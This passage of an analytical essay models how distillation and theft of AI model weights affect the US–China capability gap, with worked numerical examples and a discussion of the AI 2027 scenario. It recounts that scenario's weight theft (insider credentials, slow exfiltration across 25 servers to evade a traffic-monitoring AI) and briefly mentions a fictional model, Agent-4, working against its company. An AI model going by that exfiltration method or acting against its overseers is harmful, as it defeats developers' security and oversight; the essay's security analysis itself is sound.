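The US government has come to a similar view. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on those responsible, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. It listed the American systems each company had distilled and the reasons, such as improving at maths or code review, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically'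 siphoned AI models, says US*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities.

China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength. Both governments have obvious reasons to take these positions. Account records and traffic logs can show that a company distilled a model, but not how good its models would have been without distillation.

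People closer to the work disagree about that too. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too heavily on this method could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

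Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute points out in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026) that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. He thinks a cycle of distilling a model and then releasing a copy explains this regularity better than independent innovation does, and that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months. This is an advocacy paper, and the inference is weak, because the lag would also stay steady if both sides worked independently at the same speed or if the follower simply waited for training to get cheaper.

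The evidence that Chinese developers innovate independently comes from their published work. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, and that distillation can improve a model only so far. His examples of independent innovation include DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and a Moonshot design that lets a model handle up to a million tokens of text efficiently. Other developers, including Zhipu, have adopted DeepSeek's method.

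These are real inventions, but most of Chan's examples make a model cheaper to train or run. They don't show whether Chinese developers would have come up with reasoning models or reliable agents without seeing an American company do it first. They do suggest that followers learn partly from each other's published work, and would keep doing so whatever American companies released. Anthropic, which has an incentive to play down its rivals' abilities, also says that Chinese developers have world-class talent and that a shortage of chips is holding them back.

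Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to a natural experiment, because Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. Zhipu presumably couldn't query it at scale, yet GLM-5.3 matched it on ExploitBench about four months after the announcement. This shows that a follower can match one important ability of a restricted model quite soon. It doesn't show that Zhipu did so without copying, because by then the public had been able to use Claude Fable 5 for about two months, and Zhipu is one of the six companies in the US advisory. GLM-5.3 was also much less impressive on harder tests.

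Distillation probably accounts for an important part of the followers' speed, and their own work clearly does too. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributes, so it is worth working out how much the answer matters.

### A model of a follower that learns

Suppose a follower makes some progress by its own efforts and also learns from the leader's released models. The further behind it is, the more there is to learn. The simplest way to write this is

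follower's speed = own speed + k × gap,

where k is the number of points a year that the follower gains from each point of gap. Let the leader move at 15 points a year and release everything it builds, and let the follower's own speed be five. If the gap stays at eight points, the follower must also be moving at 15, so learning has to supply the other ten points a year. That makes k equal to 10/8, or 1.25 a year. Match time and standing lag are both 6.4 months, as in the earlier example.

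This gap corrects itself. If the leader jumps to 12 points ahead, the follower speeds up to 20 points a year, and half of the extra gap disappears in 6.7 months. If the follower gets within four points, it has less to learn, slows down to ten points a year and drops back. In general,

steady gap = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) ÷ k.

A follower like this keeps up indefinitely but never takes the lead. Broadband Breakfast reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described China this way in September 2026, saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". He would be right only if China's own pace of progress is slower than America's.

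The own speed of five is invented, and other values fit the same lag.

| Follower's own speed (points a year) | k (per year) | Match time for a released model (months) | Match time with nothing to learn from (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 6.4 | 48 |

A steady lag of 6.4 months is therefore compatible with a follower that copies nothing and with one that would need four years on its own. This is a problem for both Mahmood's argument and the claim that the same short lag proves China can innovate independently.

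The follower's progress after the leader makes a jump is more informative. A follower that learns from the leader makes up the jump, while one that doesn't stays behind by the size of it. So the cycle of jumps and recoveries that Cloutier and colleagues describe suggests that k is well above zero. But the model is too simple to fit the history. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the open models in the earlier table of ECI scores gained 12.7 points, or about 22 a year. With an own speed of five and a k of 1.25, they couldn't have gained more than about 17 a year, even when the gap was widest. Either they learned faster, or they made more progress on their own, or the scores are wrong by a few points.

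Learning from the leader's releases also makes the gain from using a stolen model for research temporary. Earlier, the extra points from faster research were permanent because the follower's speed didn't depend on the gap. Here, a follower that gains two points from a theft has two points less to learn from the leader, so it moves 2.5 points a year more slowly. It loses half of its gain in 6.7 months. While the leader keeps releasing its models, the thief mostly gets early what it would have learned anyway.

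The model also gives a rough estimate of what the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants would require. If the follower's own speed stays at five, k would have to fall from 1.25 to 0.67 for a 12-month lead, which means followers would learn about half as fast. For a 24-month lead, k would have to fall to about a quarter of its present value. Anthropic also wants to take away chips, which would reduce the follower's own speed and make the target easier to reach. Even so, the lead would take time to grow. A year after k fell to 0.67, the gap would be only about 11 points, or nine months.

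Blocking distillation might not reduce k much, because followers can also learn by reading papers, hiring people, or noticing what a new product can do. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers use American models as tools in their own research, which doesn't require training on the models' answers.

### Stealing a model before its release

Suppose the leader keeps a 160-point model secret and the follower is at 152. If the follower can't learn anything from the leader, it improves at its own pace of five points a year and needs 8/5 years, or about 19 months, to match the secret model. That is three times as long as matching a released model would take. The direct gain from stealing the model also triples, from 2.1 point-years to 6.4.

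Older releases help only a little. If the leader has released a model at 156, the follower can learn from that model up to 156 but then has to cover the last four points alone. It still needs about 16 months.

Total secrecy is unlikely, so 19 months is the extreme case for these numbers. Employees talk and change jobs, and spies look for methods as well as weights. Mahmood cites Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. Rivals also learn what is possible from a public announcement, even if the model stays private.

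More often, the leader releases the model, or something as good, after a delay. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable. They cite these delays to show that long waits before release are not new, but the delays also show how much of a head start a thief could get.

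Suppose the leader delays the release of every model by the same period after training ends, and followers match each one 6.4 months after its release. Someone who steals a model on the day its training ends would then have it for the length of that delay plus 6.4 months before followers matched it.

| Delay before release | Match time from the end of training (months) | Gap to the leader's private model (points) | Direct gain from theft (point-years) |
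|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 114 days | 10.1 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| 218 days | 13.6 | 17.0 | 9.6 |

The direct gain grows with the square of the gap, so if a developer waits as long after training to release a model as OpenAI did with GPT-4, stealing it at the end of training is worth more than four times as much as stealing it on release day.

The actual gain might be smaller. Developers test and often improve a model between the end of training and release, so an early thief may get a rougher version. Any time the follower keeps its own equivalent private must also be subtracted from these figures. The Mythos date is an assumption. If it is right, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench about six months after Anthropic had the model, rather than four.

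The extra months are one reason to prefer an unreleased model, and another is that it can be used to train other models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that the theft of internal models is the real risk to American interests. It describes how Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones to get around the shortage of chips.

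Stealing the weights of a released model adds little, because a follower can already buy the model's answers. The theft mainly saves it the fees and the trouble of replacing banned accounts. It would also let the follower avoid countermeasures, such as the altered responses that, Shepard reports, the American agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers. But stealing an unreleased model gives the follower a teacher model it would not otherwise have had.

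If the follower in the 19-month example steals the secret model and learns from it as readily as from a released one, its own models reach 160 after about 10.5 months instead of 19. After 19 months, its best model is 3.6 points better than it would have been without the theft. This gain doesn't fade as long as the leader releases nothing better, because moving ahead doesn't make the follower learn any less.

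Releasing a model gives the leader's followers something to copy, but keeping it private makes the weights more valuable to a thief, and so does blocking distillation if it works. OpenAI kept GPT-4's outputs from most competitors for the 218 days before its release, but during that time it had to guard the weights of a model that nobody could yet imitate by querying it.

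## What changes if the leader speeds up or pauses

In the eight-point example, both developers improved by 15 points a year. Suppose the leader doubles its speed to 30 points a year when it is at 160 points and the follower is at 152. The value of a theft then depends on how the follower responds. It might keep its old pace, double its own speed, or speed up only because the leader's releases give it more to learn from. The last case uses the learning follower from the previous section, which gains five points a year by its own efforts and another 1.25 for each point it trails the leader.

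| Situation | Gap (points) | Standing lag (months) | Match time (months) | Direct gain from a theft (point-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leader speeds up | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| A year later, follower at its old pace | 23 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 |
| A year later, follower at double speed | 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| A year later, follower learning from releases | 16.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
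| Eventually, follower learning from releases | 20 | 8 | 8 | 6.7 |

If the follower keeps its old pace of 15 points a year, after a year the leader is at 190 and the follower at 167. The follower's match time is then 18.4 months, almost three times what it was. The lag is only 9.2 months, less than 50% longer than before, because the leader was already moving quickly when it passed 167. The direct gain, which is the square of the gap divided by twice the follower's speed, is about eight times as large as before, so judging by the lag alone would badly underestimate how much more the weights are worth.

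The lag doesn't change for the first 6.4 months after the leader speeds up, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached at its old speed. Over that time, the gap doubles to 16 points, the match time doubles to 12.8 months, and the direct gain from a theft quadruples.

If the follower also doubles its speed, the gap stays at eight points and both measures settle at 3.2 months. A stolen model is as far above the follower's own as before, but the follower matches it in half the time, so the theft is worth half as much.

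A follower that learns from releases falls further behind until the extra learning makes up for the leader's extra speed. That happens at a gap of 20 points, where learning adds 25 points a year to the follower's own five. The lag rises only to eight months, and it can never settle above 9.6 months, however fast the leader goes. For a leader moving at f points a year,

steady lag = (f − 5) ÷ (1.25 × f) years,

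which gets closer and closer to 1/1.25, or 0.8 years. If the leader somehow moved at 150 points a year, the follower would be 116 points behind and the lag would still be only 9.3 months. No real follower could learn that fast, since learning takes chips and staff, but the example shows that a steady lag is poor evidence that the leader isn't pulling away.

This follower also depends on the leader to keep releasing its models. Suppose the leader doubles its speed and releases nothing after the 160-point model. A year later, the follower has learned all it can from that model and has just passed 160, while the leader has a private model at 190. The lag is 11.8 months, but the match time is nearly six years because the follower has to cover the last 29 points at five points a year.

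### Two opposite conclusions about fast progress

Some people think that fast progress makes weights less worth stealing because a stolen model goes out of date sooner, while others think it makes them more so because a month's lead means a larger gap in capability.

When the leader speeds up, it surpasses the stolen model sooner, but this reduces the stolen model's value only in contests of relative strength. For other uses, the stolen model becomes outdated when the follower builds one as good, which happens sooner only if the follower speeds up too.

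The second conclusion depends on the lead staying the same length in months when the leader speeds up. At 30 points a year, a month of lead is worth 2.5 points instead of 1.25, but if the lead shrinks from 6.4 months to 3.2, it is still eight points. The lead stays at 6.4 months if the follower takes a fixed time to reproduce each model, perhaps because the necessary training and testing always take about as long. Such a follower also ends up improving at 30 points a year, but 16 points behind the leader. The direct gain from a theft is then 4.3 point-years, twice what it was.

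When both sides have doubled their speed, the break-even lag is about 4.5 months, which means a theft at that lag is worth as many point-years as one at the original speed with a 6.4-month lag. The theft is worth less if the lag is shorter and more if it is longer.

The value of some uses of a stolen model depends on calendar time instead of points. Defenders who need five months to install patches don't necessarily work faster because AI is improving faster. In the earlier example, the match time was 6.4 months, so the theft accounted for all five months of their exposure. If the match time is 3.2 months, the theft accounts for only the first 3.2, because the follower would have had the ability after that anyway.

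The follower's speed also determines how much a delay reduces the direct gain from theft. Suppose security measures make a thief take three months to copy a model. If the match time is 6.4 months, the delay eliminates 72% of the direct gain. If both sides have sped up and the match time is 3.2 months, it eliminates almost all of the gain. If only the leader has sped up and the match time is 18.4 months, it eliminates only 30%. A company that is pulling away from its rivals therefore needs better security than one whose rivals are keeping up.

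### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that describes a theft of model weights while AI progress is accelerating. The AI Futures Project considered it close to the single most likely course of events, but said it was much less certain about 2027 than about 2025 and 2026. The leader in the scenario is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and the leading Chinese developer is DeepCent.

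In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once. Its leaders have to decide whether to take the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain's security improving. They wait until February 2027 and take Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. The growing gains in the table suggest that waiting makes sense for a thief that expects the leader to pull away. Waiting is also risky, and in the same story Russia waits too long and gets nothing.

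The theft takes less than two hours. The thieves use the credentials of an insider with administrator access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. They copy the 2.5-terabyte file in 25 pieces from 25 servers, slowly enough on each one to avoid a large spike in network traffic. An AI that monitors traffic detects something wrong, but too late.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) explains why OpenBrain would be so exposed. He adapts RAND's five security levels so that each means a 95% chance of stopping a certain kind of attacker from stealing the weights within two months. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 stops ordinary operations by state agencies, and level 5 stops a top-priority operation, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, by one of the most capable states. OpenBrain is at level 3 when China attacks. The theft prompts it to move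 to level 4, but getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year even with a major government effort.

By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. AI speeds up DeepCent's research on algorithms by a factor of 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent is progressing at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and the gap is "more likely to lengthen than shorten".

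China goes from six months behind to two, but it is probably further behind in ECI points than before. The scenario assumes that algorithms account for about half of normal progress and that the other half, from more computing power, doesn't speed up. OpenBrain's 10-fold research speed in June would then make its overall progress about 5.5 times as fast as normal, and its 25-fold speed in August about 13 times. If normal progress is 15 points a year, OpenBrain gained between 14 and 33 points in the last two months, compared with 7.5 points in six months at the normal pace. The gap in points has therefore at least roughly doubled, though the ECI may not mean much for AI that advanced.

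The theft still helped a great deal. If China had somehow stayed six months behind without stealing anything, in August it would have had a model about as good as Agent-2, and having the Agent-2 file would no longer have given it a direct gain. China is ahead of that level because it used the stolen model in its own research, and because its last spy passed on the design of Agent-3 before the White House had OpenBrain's employees wiretapped and caught the spy.

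The two-month lag also understates what a second theft would be worth, because a follower at half the leader's pace needs about four months to cover what the leader covered in two. One of the scenario's writers argues that another theft wouldn't be worth the effort. That conclusion still holds, but it depends more on OpenBrain's slow connections than on the short lag. By then, OpenBrain has restricted its connections so that copying a model takes over three months. The thief would have at most one month to use the model before it could have matched it independently, and would get about a sixteenth of the direct gain.

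#### Does a lead compound?

Dean expects American companies to improve their security in 2026 because their lead of about six months is about to matter more. He argues that a lead in research speed "has the ability to compound". A better model speeds up work on the next one, which speeds up work on the one after that.

Whether a faster leader widens the gap depends on whether the gap is measured in points or in months. Suppose each developer's speed doubles every six months and the follower retraces the leader's path exactly six months later. The gap in points then doubles every six months, but the follower stays six months behind and still takes six months to match any given leader model. The leader's advantage in months grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to cover the same stretch of the path.

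In the scenario, the follower takes longer because it has fewer chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that China will keep about 12% of the world's AI computing power and combine most of it in one national project, while the two or three largest users each reach 15–20% by the end of 2027. In a later post defending the scenario, AI Futures Project argued that more talent wouldn't make up for this shortage. By its estimate, even a thousandfold increase in top-quality researchers, in the form of AI, would make progress only 25 times as fast, because researchers have to wait for experiments to run. But it expected algorithmic secrets to keep leaking in both directions through departing staff, published papers and spying, which would stop either side from getting very far ahead on methods alone.

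The scenario combines parts of all three cases. The follower speeds up because it has stolen a model that helps with research. It learns from the leader more through spies than through releases. But it can't match the leader's speed without more chips.

#### How the scenario compares with events

Progress has been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August 2026, the group put the figure at roughly 70–90%. In the scenario, AI can fully replace OpenBrain's human programmers by March 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would happen in mid-2027. However, the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, was mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

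In the August review, AI Futures Project called the six-month Chinese lag basically right and cited an analysis that put the gap at about seven months. It also thought 12% was still a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power.

But the Chinese government doesn't appear to have merged the country's AI projects, as it starts to do in the story in mid-2026. China's chips are also less concentrated than in the story. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was already using 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A Chinese company that stole a model today would therefore probably get less research out of it than DeepCent does.

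However, stealing the model might be easier than in the scenario. AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached level 3 overall, because neither is secure against current AI agents, but it thinks they may protect the weights themselves better.

### The last time the frontier sped up

The leader's speed has nearly doubled once already. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete also show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models have improved by only six.

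Followers sped up too. In the May 2026 edition of the scores, the best open-weight score rose from 133.1 (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) to 151.6 (Kimi K2.6, April 2026). That is 18.5 points in just under 16 months, or 14 points a year, the same rate as the frontier. The gap to the leading closed model shrank from about ten points to six. At the old pace of eight points a year, open-weight models would have gained only 10.5 points, and the gap would have grown to 14.

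It is harder to tell whether followers sped up independently or by learning from the leader's releases. The two explanations imply different gaps before April 2024. If the gap was always about eight points, followers would have been a year behind at the leader's old speed. The learning follower, with the same invented numbers as before, would have been only 2.4 points, or 3.6 months, behind.

Llama 3.1 was only about two points behind the best closed model in July 2024, which fits the learning follower. But the gap is unusually small on the day a strong open model is released. On the SemiAnalysis tests, no open model matched even GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 came out, which fits a long lag better. Neither observation is strong enough to show which is right.

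Followers may not catch up as quickly after a second acceleration. The first came from a new way of training models, and DeepSeek produced a model similar to o1-preview in 4.3 months. If the next comes from AI doing more of the leader's research, a follower would need AI that is just as useful for research and enough chips to run it, and it couldn't get either just by seeing that the leader's idea works.

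Some signs suggest that this acceleration has started. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to the doubling in the worked example. Because that estimate covers unreleased models, it could show a change before public scores do. The frontier gained 16 points in the roughly 13 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which matches the old trend. Fable 5.2 then raised the total to 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. The faster pace comes entirely from that one model, so it is too early to call it a new trend.

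The published lags can't settle this yet. AISI warned that the lag it reported in hacking, four to seven months, doesn't predict whether followers will repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had only matched closed models from before those jumps. This is the same delay as in the worked example, where the lag stayed at 6.4 months while the gap doubled. GLM-5.3's mixed results since then suggest that followers have repeated only part of the jumps.

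The gap in points would show sooner that the leader had sped up, because it changes as soon as the leader's pace does. But measuring it requires frequent testing of the newest models on both sides, and with current methods a change of two or three points could easily be noise.

### If the leader pauses

If the leader pauses, the frontier stops moving. In the eight-point example, a follower that keeps gaining 15 points a year reaches the leader's level of 160 after one match time, 6.4 months, and is seven points ahead after a year.

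The standing lag doesn't show that the follower is catching up during a pause. Three months into the pause, the gap has fallen from eight points to 4.3, but the follower is still at the level the leader reached 6.4 months earlier, just as it was when the pause began. The lag stays at 6.4 months until the follower draws level.

A follower that learns from the leader takes longer to catch up, because it has less to learn as it gets closer. With the same numbers as before, it needs 10.5 months to match the leader's last model if the leader has released that model, and about 19 months if it can't learn from the leader at all. After that, it has to progress on its own, at five points a year. The more a follower depends on copying, the longer the leader can pause without losing its lead.

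Shortly before *AI 2027* splits into its two endings, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using its latest model, Agent-4, because it seems to be working against the company. The managers hesitate because their Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and a pause by one side could give China the lead. But the two-month lag means that DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was two months ago. At half of OpenBrain's August pace, DeepCent would need about four months to catch up, so the managers could pause for longer than they think. They might have less than four months if DeepCent's research continued to accelerate, or if it stole Agent-4.

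A theft removes this safety margin. If a follower steals the leader's best model on the first day of a pause, it catches up immediately and takes the lead as soon as it improves on that model. The direct gain is still 2.1 point-years if the follower's own speed stays at 15 points a year, because pausing the leader doesn't change how soon the follower would have matched the stolen model. But the follower now gets ahead, which it couldn't do while the leader kept moving, so a company that wants to be able to pause for safety reasons has an additional reason to guard its weights.

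Sabotage might also stop the leader. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security* that data centres would need strong protection even if China caught up and had nothing left to steal. Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on level 5 security, thinks that once AI does much of the research, a project that loses days, weeks or months to sabotage might never recover. The leader does lose more progress from a delay when it is moving faster. In a lost month it would lose 1.25 points at 15 points a year, and about 16 points at OpenBrain's pace in August 2027.

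The pauses of 2026 were much smaller than any of this. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in August in one type of training for OpenAI's latest models. At 15 points a year, even stopping all progress for two weeks would have held the frontier back by only about 0.6 points. OpenAI paused training again in September, according to the Associated Press. The frontier is the best that any developer has reached, and AI Futures Project estimated early in the year that the top American companies were within two months of each other. When one of them pauses, another can soon be in front. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 that autumn, so the frontier kept moving.

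OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September. Withholding a finished model, unlike pausing research, preserves the leader's advantage and makes the weights more valuable to a thief.

If both sides agree to slow down, the follower slows along with the frontier. The table again covers a follower that moves at its own steady pace, with the theft on the first day.

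| Who slows down | Match time (months) | Gap a year later, without a theft (points) | Direct gain from a theft (point-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.4 | 8 | 2.1 |
| The leader stops | 6.4 | Follower 7 ahead | 2.1 |
| Both halve their speed | 12.8 | 8 | 4.3 |
| Both stop | Never matched | 8 | 8 for every year of the pause |

An agreed slowdown preserves the leader's advantage in points, but it makes a theft more valuable because the follower would need longer to match the stolen model on its own. If both sides stop completely, the follower can catch up only by stealing the weights, and the gain lasts as long as the pause does. The two governments in *AI 2027* briefly consider a treaty and wonder how they could monitor it. Large data centres are hard to hide, so each side might be able to check that the other had stopped training, but it would have more trouble checking that the other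 wasn't running a stolen copy of its best model.
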